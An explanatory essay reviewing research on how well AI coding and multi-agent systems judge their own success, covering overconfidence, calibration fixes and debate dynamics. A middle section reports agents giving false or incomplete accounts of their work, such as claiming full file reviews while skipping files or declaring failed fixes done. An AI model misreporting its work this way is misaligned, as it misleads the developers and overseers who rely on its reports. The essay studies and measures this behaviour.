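Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software problems that typically require changes to several files. GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a repair counted as successful if it passed the tests. Separate copies of each model then estimated the chance of success. They could read the code but couldn't change or run it.

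One copy received only the task and the untouched code. Another followed the run and gave estimates at three points. A third received the finished patch, the proposed change to the code. The fourth also received the patch but was instructed to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
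| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| **Repairs that worked** | **35%** | **22%** | **27%** |

When the models reviewed finished patches, their estimates of success were 34 to 55 points too high. Anyone who knew a model's success rate from past results could have done better by using that rate as the estimate for every patch. This would have lowered the Brier score from 0.40 to 0.23 for GPT, from 0.36 to 0.20 for Claude, and from 0.65 to 0.17 for Gemini.

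The errors were also mostly overestimates. Across all the models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful repairs were below 30%.

The estimates also barely separated working repairs from failed ones. After the work, AUROC was 0.58 for GPT, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini. The estimates made before the work were slightly better, at 0.62, 0.64 and 0.53, even though the copies that made them had less information. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, none of these differences is statistically significant.

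Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task was. One task was to add support for a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an option in another program. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

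The reviewers saw each patch as another agent's work, so these results can't come from ownership bias, the tendency of models to be more confident in text from their own turn. An agent asked to judge its own patch at the end of its session could be even more overconfident.

Confidence fell during the work in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but by about the same amount whether the run went on to succeed or fail. Claude's confidence fell slightly further in successful runs, by 46 points compared with 38 in failed ones. Stopping every run in which confidence collapsed would therefore have discarded successful runs as readily as failed ones. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the last.

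Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate of the chance of success was 17%, ten points too low, but it was back at 61% for the finished patches.

### How much a search for bugs helps

The instruction to look for bugs lowered expected calibration error for all three models: from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

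In one case, a one-line patch was supposed to make a missing identifier appear in a library catalogue's search results. The ordinary reviewer found the line sensible and gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, correctly found that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

However, when most repairs fail, any instruction that lowers a model's estimates of success will improve its calibration, even if the model detects no additional faults. To separate better detection from a general drop in confidence, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for patches that worked and for patches that didn't.

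| Fall in estimate when looking for bugs | Working patches | Failed patches | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT, the gain came only from a downward shift in stated confidence. Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a curve from stated confidence to known outcomes, brought the ordinary reviews to an ECE of 0.01 without any search for bugs. But those reviews separate good patches from bad ones so poorly that most of their corrected numbers will end up close to 35%, so the low ECE is less impressive than it sounds.

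The fall on working patches was about half as large as the fall on failed ones for Claude, and a little over a quarter as large for Gemini. The extra fall on failed patches looks like real detection of faults, but with so few tasks it could still be chance (p = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini).

Even when all three models agreed, they were usually wrong. Before starting work, they made the same prediction, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

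### Evidence from other models

The sample is small, and newer models have since replaced all three. But Kaddour and colleagues report that Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) also found every model overconfident in a study of models' predictions of their own success before and during coding tasks.

*Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked open-weight models to forecast their success on computer-terminal tasks before starting, from the task description alone. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 points, and two models with 9 billion parameters overestimated theirs by 22 and 38. On a harder set, the gaps grew by two or three points because the models lowered their forecasts by less than their success fell.

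These gaps are mostly smaller than the 35 to 77 points that Kaddour and colleagues found when agents predicted their success before starting work. This may be because the newer models solve more tasks, rather than because they judge their own success better. An agent that solves 80% of its tasks can't overestimate its success rate by more than 20 points, and this maximum shrinks as the success rate rises. The success rate doesn't limit AUROC in this way, so AUROC is more useful for comparing generations of models.

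Changing how agents are asked for their confidence doesn't seem to remove their overconfidence. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three methods, and the agents' confidence exceeded their success rate with all of them. The paper proposes that an agent committed to an action tends to justify it instead of criticising it. The confidence scores were still somewhat useful for ranking, so unlike GPT's patch reviews, they could become usable after a correction based on past results.

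No one appears to have run the full before, during and after experiment on the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence is *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), in which ten models reviewed work and accepted or rejected it. Claude Fable 5 accepted 93% of the wrong work. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best at telling correct work from wrong work, but it still accepted 77% of the wrong work, along with 92% of the correct work. GPT-6 Astra was much stricter, but it accepted 40% of the wrong work and 42% of the correct work, so its decisions had almost nothing to do with whether the work was correct.

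For a yes-or-no verdict, AUROC is halfway between 0.5 and 1 when the difference between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong work is 50 points:

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{correct}) - \Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})\bigr).$$

This gives about 0.58 for Opus 5.5 and 0.51 for GPT-6 Astra, the same range as the older models' ordinary reviews. Reviewing may have improved anyway, since the tasks are different and a benchmark can include unusually deceptive faults. But the figures show that a much more capable model can still judge finished work poorly.

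### Search raises confidence and running code lowers it

The reviewers of those 100 repairs could only read code, whereas agents can usually run it too. Which tools an agent has seems to affect its confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of one small model, Qwen2.5 3B: one without tools, one with a tool and instructions for using it, and one with further reinforcement learning on tool use. The tool was a search tool for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics problems.

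To keep the comparison fair, the researchers looked only at questions that all three versions got wrong. Lower average confidence on these questions is better.

| Average confidence in wrong answers | No tool | Tool, prompted | Tool, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (NQ), search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Factual questions (HotpotQA), search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024), code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
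| Mathematics (MATH-500), code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while a code interpreter made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to what the tools return. Search returns pages of loosely relevant text, which can appear to support a mistake. An interpreter returns a definite result or an error message, which can contradict the model.

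The explanation is sensible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The search questions were all factual and the code questions all mathematical, so the difference in confidence could come from the subject rather than the tool. In the prompted version, the model was also new to the interpreter and solved fewer problems with it than without it, so some of its drop in confidence may reflect trouble using the tool. Even 87% confidence in a wrong answer is much too high. The result is best read as a warning that searching may make an agent more confident without making its answer correct.

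The researchers then trained search agents with several calibration rewards, which cut ECE by up to 68%. Under the reward by Damani and colleagues, a right answer given with 0% confidence scores no more than a wrong one given with 0%. The researchers' preferred reward addresses this by giving at least one point for any right answer and at most zero for any wrong one, with confidence changing the score only within those limits. It raised AUROC by up to 17%, so the agents had become better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, in addition to any general lowering of confidence. The improvement carried over from searching a stored copy of Wikipedia to a noisier web search.

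### Training an agent to expect failure

That training still concerns the final answer of a search. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (October 2026) instead trained an agent to predict, at every step of a run, the result of the whole run.

At each step, the agent writes an action and its confidence that this run will succeed. During training it makes six attempts at each task, and the result of an attempt becomes the label for all its steps. A step with confidence $c$ in a run with outcome $Y$ then earns a reward based on the Brier score:

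$$1 - (c - Y)^2.$$

If the run fails, a step where the agent stated 80% confidence receives a reward of 0.36, and a step where it stated 20% receives 0.96. The agent is also rewarded for completing the task, and each version of the reward included another term to keep the confidence values from bunching together.

The main test used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Four versions of the reward lowered ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115, and the agent still completed about a fifth of its tasks. Hathidara acknowledges that most of the improvement came from the agent learning how often it fails. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Failed runs last longer, so only 5.7% of all steps came from successful runs. An agent that reported 5.7% confidence at every step would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of about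 0.054. The trained agents' Brier scores were between 0.044 and 0.054, only slightly better at best.

The first three steps of a run give a fairer picture because the run's length can't indicate its outcome that early. On these steps, training raised AUROC from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share from successful runs rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. Before training, the agent's most likely first estimate was 50% for each of 64 tasks, and it began to distinguish hard tasks from easy ones only after seeing the results of its first actions. After training, its first estimate was already somewhat informative.

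The agent couldn't predict which attempts at a task would succeed. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task removes any credit for knowing that the task is hard. On this comparison, AUROC over the first three steps was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards, with no reliable gain. The agent had learned which kinds of task it usually fails, but not how to recognise when its current attempt was going wrong. Its predictions could help an engineer decide which tasks to hand over, but not when to interrupt a run.

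There was some foresight of this kind in a second environment, a text-based game. AUROC for attempts at the same task rose by 0.265 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full run. Each result comes from a single training run of a small model, so the difference between the two environments may not replicate.

An agent's network may already contain some of the information needed to predict whether it will succeed. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) studied models with between 6.7 and 14 billion parameters on programming and database tasks. They predicted success from the agents' internal activity and how it changed over a run, and these predictions were consistently better than those based on the agents' output. The researchers had to extract this information themselves, as with the probes that predict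 whether a model's answer is right.

### Reports that the work is done

When an agent finishes a task, it usually writes a report without giving a probability that the work succeeded, and the developer takes its plain statements as confident ones. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies such reports in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents.

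In one of these conversations, a developer asked an agent to fix server errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist before anything used them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only when challenged, and found that the new routine discarded every command it received because each block of commands began with a comment.

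In that case, the agent had done real work but made a false claim about what the work achieved, which is a typical combination. Another agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". A third reported that a production service was "deployed and healthy" when the service was healthy but still running the old version.

In a random sample of 435 reports, Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. They also categorized 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after a developer objected. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, 13% misdescribed an action or result, 12% gave a wrong or unproven technical explanation, and 8% credited the work to the wrong file, version or source. Some claims fit more than one category. Users sent an average of 4.3 more messages to deal with a problem. The 339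 claims include only errors that someone noticed, so subtler kinds may be more common than these percentages suggest.

Many overstated claims could be honest mistakes. An agent that can't tell a good patch from a bad one will often wrongly report success. Poor judgment doesn't explain false statements about what the agent did, because the evidence is in its own record.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this second kind in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked 12 models to review sets of files in five scenarios, such as a security audit, and to report the scope of their review. Each model could take in all the files at once. A program then checked which files the agent had opened. It used a lenient criterion, counting a file as covered if the agent had seen at least one line that appeared nowhere else.

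Agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of 1,140 runs. In those incomplete reviews, they explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything 53% of the time, didn't mention the gap 27% of the time, and admitted it only 20% of the time. The share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader, through either a false claim or an omission, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Models also differed in how they misled readers. When Grok-4.6 missed files, it falsely claimed a full review in only 10% of cases but didn't mention the gap in 66%.

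The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents missed 58% of the defects when they falsely claimed that their review was complete, and 32% when they had covered every file. They missed 77% when they admitted a gap, but their readers then knew that the review was incomplete.

These rates apply to demanding reviews. Simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the researchers built larger ones with evidence spread across many files. An agent that fixes one function and runs one test has far less opportunity to skip work.

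Agents' admissions of failure seem to be much more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents built or improved other agents and then reported on the result. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. In one false report, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final program that differed from every version it had run. Although 21 reports is a small sample, the pattern makes sense if agents gain only from claiming success.

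Smyth and colleagues offer two such explanations. Graders in training may have rewarded reports that looked complete because they couldn't tell whether the work was complete. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported, so they never learned to value the work over the report. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of its o3 model, in which the company attributed the model's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. In response, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 94% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

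### How Anthropic measures false claims

Anthropic's automated audit for invented file contents also counts false claims that a task was completed. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, also released as Fable 5.1, was less likely than previous Claude models to make such claims.

The company also screens its training runs with a classifier that flags an episode when the model's final account of its work contradicts what it did. The classifier is built to catch only clear-cut cases. On a shared set of training tasks, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Other recent models were between 0.16% and 0.30%, so Mythos 5.1's rate is among the lowest but not unusual.

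These rates are far lower than those from outside tests, even for the same model. Anthropic flagged Fable 5 in 0.20% of episodes across the model's full range of training tasks. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 falsely claimed complete coverage in 39 of 100 runs. Part of the gap comes from the tasks, since the file reviews were designed to be long and tedious, and part probably comes from the detector. A classifier looking for obvious contradictions could easily miss that an agent skipped four files out of sixty, because noticing this requires comparing a list of files with a log. Like the audit scores, these rates don't show how often a customer receives a false report.

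In a separate test in the report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic gives the model the record of an earlier coding session that contains clear signs of failure, such as failed tests or missing features, and asks it to summarise the work. Some requests are neutral and some congratulate the model on doing a great job. A summary counts as dishonest if the model doesn't volunteer the failures. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an article on a company's website, gives the rate as 4.6% for the new model and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's written description is consistent with those numbers but less exact, putting earlier models above 50% and Mythos 5 slightly behind Opus 4.8 but well ahead of the rest.

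The drop is large, but neither figure measures how often a model is dishonest in normal use. Anthropic chose sessions in which the original model had misled the user, so the test is harder than everyday work. The sessions are also shorter than real ones with similar failures, and the model being tested summarises work it didn't do.

Success on this test does not carry over to the file reviews, where 40 of Fable 5's 53 incomplete reviews were misleading. This is probably because an unopened file leaves nothing in the record for the model to mention, unlike a failed test, which produces an error message. The same report lists cases from internal use at the company, including one where Claude said it had tested work end to end when it had not.

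Anthropic released Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, includes a section for cases where the agent ends its turn before the work is done, so unfinished work remains a practical concern.

Checking a report against the record of the work is more promising than asking whether the work looks right. Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in agents' reports, using the logs behind them. It caught 60% of the unfaithful claims, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they had it compare each claim with the log in turn and look for the kinds of error they had catalogued, it caught 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct. The method can only test a claim against what the agent recorded. If an agent repairs a program but nobody runs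 it, the log can show that success is unproven but not whether the repair works.

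## How confidence changes when agents talk to each other

When a developer can't tell from a log whether a fix works, they can ask more agents to review it. If five agents review it and all approve, the developer will probably trust it more than if only one had. Many systems automate this step by having several agents answer the same question, often after reading and criticising one another's answers, and treating agreement as a sign that the answer is right. Agreement is stronger evidence when the agents make errors independently.

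### What five votes are worth

Suppose five agents answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{5-k} = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683$$

If five agents are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right about 68% of the time. With 25 such agents, the figure rises to about 85%. If the five agents make identical errors, they always agree and are still right only 60% of the time, so the other four don't improve accuracy.

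The effect on confidence is larger than on accuracy. Independent agents rarely vote unanimously, but when they do, the chance they are right is $0.6^5/(0.6^5+0.4^5)$, or 88%. In the middle row of the table, four agents copy the fifth on a random half of the questions and vote independently on the rest.

| Errors | Majority right | Vote unanimous | Right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 68% | 9% | 88% |
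| Copied on half the questions | 64% | 54% | 62% |
| Identical | 60% | 100% | 60% |

When agents copy answers on half the questions, the group's accuracy falls by only four points, but a unanimous vote becomes barely better evidence than a single opinion. Someone who tracked only accuracy would hardly notice the change.

The same double counting can happen when a system combines confidence scores. If two agents agree, with confidences $c_1$ and $c_2$ that rest on independent evidence, the probability that they are right is

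$$\frac{c_1c_2}{c_1c_2+(1-c_1)(1-c_2)}.$$

If two agents are each 80% confident in the same answer, adding their log-odds, $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, gives a combined confidence of 94%. If one agent has only repeated the other's reasoning, the combined confidence should still be 80%. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) found that this formula made pairs of debating models overconfident. They corrected it by multiplying the sum by a discount $w$, fitted to past results. In this example, lowering $w$ from 1 to 0.5 reduces the combined confidence from 94% to 80%. The discount improved calibration without changing how the answers ranked.

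Real agents' errors are strongly correlated. For example, the three coding models that forecast their own success mostly made the same wrong forecasts without communicating with each other.

### Who sees whose answer

In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly agents' results correlate in five common arrangements. They built 20 agents by combining four open-weight models with five prompting styles, and gave them questions on trivia, common misconceptions, academic subjects, mathematics and reasoning. In every arrangement, the most common answer becomes the group's answer, and the share of agents who gave it, the *vote share*, serves as the group's confidence.

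| Arrangement | What agents see before giving a final answer | Added correlation between two agents | ECE of vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent voting | Nothing | (baseline) | 0.180 |
| Coordinator with helpers | The coordinator sees the helpers' answers, and the helpers see nothing | 0.01 | 0.176 |
| Tree | Agents above the bottom layer each see two answers from below | 0.07 | 0.148 |
| Debate | Everyone sees all the other first answers, then may revise | 0.12 | 0.146 |
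| Chain | Agents answer in turn and see every earlier answer | 0.18 | 0.195 |

The baseline correlation is 0.35 for two agents that never communicate and have different models and prompting styles, probably in part because the same questions are hard for all the agents. In the five-agent example, copying on 35% of the questions would produce the same correlation and reduce the probability that a unanimous vote is correct from 88% to about 64%.

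The correlation between two agents is about 0.10 higher when they run on the same model, but only 0.01 higher when they share a prompting style. Telling five copies of one model to reason in five different ways therefore seems to do little to make their errors independent. The shared-model figure needs some caution, because the researchers also report that their regression explains essentially as much variance without the shared-model variable.

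The last column of the table shows that debate's vote share is better calibrated on average than that of independent voting, even though debate makes agents' errors more alike. This happens because a vote share can either overstate or understate the chance that the answer is correct.

### Scattered mistakes and false agreement

Huang and colleagues define one failure for each direction. For questions on which the winning answer's vote share is close to some value $s$, let $A(s)$ be the fraction on which that answer is right, $R(s)$ the average vote share of its strongest rival, and $D(s)$ the average dependence among the agents that back the winning answer.

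*Diversity-induced underconfidence* occurs when

$$A(s) > s \quad\text{and}\quad R(s) \ll s.$$

The winning answer is right more often than its vote share suggests, and no rival answer has much support. Suppose six of 15 agents solve a mathematics problem and the other nine each give a different wrong answer. The correct answer gets only 40% of the vote, but each wrong answer gets just one vote.

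*Communication-induced overconfidence* occurs when

$$A(s) < s \quad\text{and}\quad D(s) \gg 0.$$

Here the winning answer is right less often than its vote share suggests, and the votes for it depend strongly on one another. For example, if the first agents in a chain write down a popular myth and most of the later ones repeat it, 12 of 15 may vote for it. That 80% vote share reflects little more than the first few agents' opinions. Despite the name, communication is not the only possible cause, because agents that had all learned the myth in training would agree on it without talking.

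Agents that vote independently on grade-school mathematics are clearly underconfident, while agents that answer questions about common misconceptions in a chain are overconfident. Debate concentrates votes on fewer answers. This probably helps when the agents' mistakes were scattered and hurts when they converge on a myth, so debate isn't safe for every kind of question even though it does well on average.

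Average accuracy can hide how much communication changes agents' answers. In the chain, 32% of the agents that had answered a misconception question correctly on their own got it wrong after seeing others' answers, while only 9% of those that had been wrong became right. Average accuracy still rose by 0.6 points because few agents were right to begin with. The final vote count doesn't show whether an agent corrected its vote or abandoned it under the influence of others.

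To tell such votes apart, Huang and colleagues compare each group with a version of itself that didn't communicate:

1. The same agents answer the same question twice, once in the chosen arrangement and once alone.
2. Each run becomes a network of agents. It records their confidence and votes, and how often each pair has been right or wrong together on the 20 most similar training questions. The network for the communicating run also records who could see whom.
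3. A neural network turns the communicating run into a list of numbers $h^T$ and the silent run into a list $h^0$.
4. From $h^T$, $h^0$ and the difference $h^T-h^0$, it estimates the probability that the winning answer is right.

The estimator can then learn to give less weight to agreement that appears only after the agents talk. Averaged over all the arrangements, ECE fell from 0.180 for the raw vote share to 0.056 with the estimator, and AUROC rose from 0.728 to 0.836. Rescaling the vote share, a much simpler method, achieved most of the improvement in ECE, bringing it down to 0.070. But it left AUROC at 0.726, so it didn't help distinguish trustworthy 80% votes from untrustworthy ones. The estimator also worked well on arrangements left out of its training, with an average AUROC of 0.822.

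An earlier version of the method that used only the communicating run reached an AUROC of 0.813. Adding the silent run raised it to 0.819, a gain smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Most of the benefit came from knowing which agents tend to fail together, which a developer could learn from a record of past answers without running every question twice.

### Confidence in discussions that end wrong

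Agents' own stated confidence, which is separate from the vote share the system calculates, also changes during a discussion. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked it in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. In their October study, groups of agents, usually three, five or seven, made 7,300 attempts at tasks from eight datasets. The tasks covered finance, medicine, ethics, academic multiple choice, programming, and questions that require facts from several documents. The agents ran on open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters.

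On most tasks, each agent first answered alone and stated its confidence. In up to four further rounds, it saw the other agents' answers, confidence and explanations, and could revise its own. The first-round averages below were calculated from the final figures and the reported rises.

| Average stated confidence | Ended right | Ended wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 87.6 | 78.9 | 8.7 |
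| Final round | 93.10 | 89.34 | 3.8 |
| Rise | 5.54 | 10.49 | |

Confidence rose almost twice as much in discussions that ended wrong as in those that ended right, partly because agents in the first group started lower and had more room to rise. As a share of the remaining distance to 100, the increases were similar: 50% in discussions that ended wrong and 45% in those that ended right. Discussion seems to close about the same proportion of that distance whatever the outcome. As a result, both groups ended closer to 100, and the confidence gap between them, which could have warned a reader of a wrong answer, shrank by more than half.

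Agents that changed their answers became more confident, by 10.6 points in discussions that ended with the right answer and 7.4 points in those that ended with a wrong one. One would expect an agent that has just discovered its own mistake to be more cautious. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) offers a possible explanation: a model's stated confidence reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer, while its token probabilities follow the evidence more closely. Agreement from other agents could make an agent readier to commit without giving it a new reason to think the answer is true.

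Pitre and colleagues also sorted 3,211 failed discussions into six categories of error. One discussion can fall into several.

| Category | Share of failed discussions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 94.9% | The group keeps a wrong interpretation after someone corrects it |
| Consensus | 83.4% | Agents agree before anyone has checked the answer |
| Coordination | 53.0% | A moderator picks the wrong answer |
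| Tools and evidence | 44.5% | Agents ignore a relevant search result |
| Reasoning | 43.3% | An agent misreads the question |
| Communication | 14.2% | Nobody challenges a weak argument |

The top figure is less striking than it looks, since a discussion that ends wrong has almost by definition failed to recover. A comparison with 500 successful discussions is more informative. Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both groups, but agents agreed too early in 71% of the failures and only 20% of the successes. This gap may be inflated, because the language model that labelled the failures knew they were failures, while the one that labelled the successes didn't know how they had ended.

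Groups were still more accurate after discussion on the six datasets without programming. The majority was right in 39% of cases after the first round, and the final answer was right in 56%. But on ethical judgments, discussion turned a right majority into a wrong answer in 12% of cases and a wrong majority into a right answer in 3%.

Members who were right when most of the others were wrong also prevailed less often in larger groups. With three agents, a correct minority prevailed in 8% of discussions and lost in 11%; with seven, it prevailed in 2.5% and lost in 18%. On questions that needed several documents, letting agents retrieve them cut failures from 75% to 36%, while going from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures.

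How quickly agents agree also helps predict whether they are right. Groups that agreed in the first round, before any agent had seen another's answer, were right 82% of the time, compared with 46% for groups that needed more rounds. Harder questions take longer to settle, so this doesn't show that the extra rounds did harm. But a system that records only the final agreement loses this useful evidence about whether the answer is right.

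Discussion may be most useful when the first answer is doubtful. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) describes a system that classifies how the parts of an argument relate. Debating every case improved 249 classifications and worsened 236. When the system's confidence margin was below 0.6, debate improved 54 answers and worsened 41. Above 0.8, it changed 49 answers, 62% of them for the worse. Lin and colleagues add that the value of a debate also depends on the number of rounds, the speaking order, and whether agents see one another's reasoning or only the conclusions.

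### Debaters who both expect to win

The agents in the discussions above were supposed to cooperate. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) instead set ten models against each other in 60 three-round policy debates and had each side privately rate its chance of winning.

This design can reveal overconfidence without an answer key, because only one side can win. The two sides' chances of winning should therefore add up to 100% and average 50%, whoever has the better case. The debaters' average confidence rose from 72.9% to 83.3% over the debate, so the two sides' combined total rose from about 146% to 167%. By then each debater had read its opponent's best arguments, which should have made at least one of them less confident.

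A confident debater can also mislead an agent judging between two claims. In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had one agent give a true answer while another vigorously defended a false one. A judge running on the same model then picked one. They measured how often the false answer won, giving more weight to verdicts the judge was confident in. They found that even small models could persuade a judge to pick the false answer, often with the judge highly confident in its choice.

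Both studies are from the first half of 2025, and the judges in the second had only 3 to 14 billion parameters, so the leading models of late 2026 may not behave the same way. However, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found ownership bias, a preference for its own answers, in OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2. This suggests the problem hasn't gone away, because such a bias could lead both sides of a debate to expect to win.

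### Persuasion across a network

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), from August, follows persuasion through groups of 18 to 42 agents. The researchers arranged the agents like users of a social network, where they could post, comment, like and repost. One agent argued for a policy statement, or two argued on opposite sides. After each of ten rounds, every other agent answered a question about the statement with seven options, from full opposition to full support. If the model gave the options probabilities $p_1$ to $p_7$, its belief was

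$$b = \sum_{k=1}^{7} p_k\,\frac{k-1}{6},$$

which runs from 0 to 1. The team ran 4,400 simulations with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two versions of Gemini 2.5.

With a single persuader, 53% of the GPT-4o agents moved at least 0.10 towards the statement and ended up supporting it. Adding an opponent limited this persuasion, and on average the agents finished close to the view the model gives without discussion. However, the opponent also made many agents' beliefs swing back and forth.

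The title emphasizes cascades more than the results support. When two persuaders competed, seeing their posts directly was associated with a total shift over a run of 0.16 to 0.26 towards the supporter and 0.22 to 0.32 towards the opponent. Posts that ordinary agents relayed for the opponent were associated with a shift of only 0.015 to 0.053, and the shifts associated with posts relayed for the supporter were even less consistent. With one persuader, the estimates for both direct and relayed posts were close to zero. These figures are associations, since the experimenters didn't randomly assign which posts each agent saw.

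The agents' messages were a poor guide to how far their attitudes had moved. Only 0.18% of messages announced a reversal and 12.4% softened an earlier position, so someone who reads only the messages may miss most of the movement. The study measures attitudes to policies, which have no correct answer, so it can't show whether agents grew overconfident about facts. Messages can also overstate how much agents have changed. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that agents that yield to a majority still represent their original premise internally.

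### Stubborn about its own answer, easily swayed by criticism

Agents can grow more confident as they talk, but models also give in too easily. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models abandoned correct answers after a partner objected with invalid arguments.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, found both faults in Google's Gemma 3 12B. They asked the model to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then told it another model's answer and accuracy, though this adviser was fictitious. In some trials its first answer stayed visible to the model, and in others the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". They calculated the model's confidence from token probabilities and compared it with that of an ideal reasoner given the same advice.

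| | Own answer hidden | Own answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer, all trials | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Changed its answer after opposing advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Confidence in first answer, no advice | About right | 21 points too high |
| Confidence in first answer, opposing advice | 30 points too low | 9 points too high |

Two separate biases affect the model's confidence. Seeing its own answer makes the model more confident in it, even when nothing else has changed. Opposing advice moves the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should, while supporting advice has about the right effect.

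Suppose the model is 80% sure and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.7} = 0.63,$$

so it should keep its answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would leave it at about 37%, and it would switch. If the first answer were visible, the extra 21 points or so would bring it back above 50%, and it would hold on. The same model can therefore look stubborn or spineless depending on what is in front of it.

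The model's tendency to keep its first answer goes beyond copying whatever answer it is shown. In a very easy task, choosing which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it was shown its real answer.

GPT-4o and a larger Gemma model showed both biases. OpenAI's o1-preview also stuck to its answers when they were visible, but the team couldn't test how it weighed advice without access to its probabilities. These models are all old now. GPT-5.2's ownership bias suggests that newer models still favor their own answers, but it isn't evidence of how they react to criticism.

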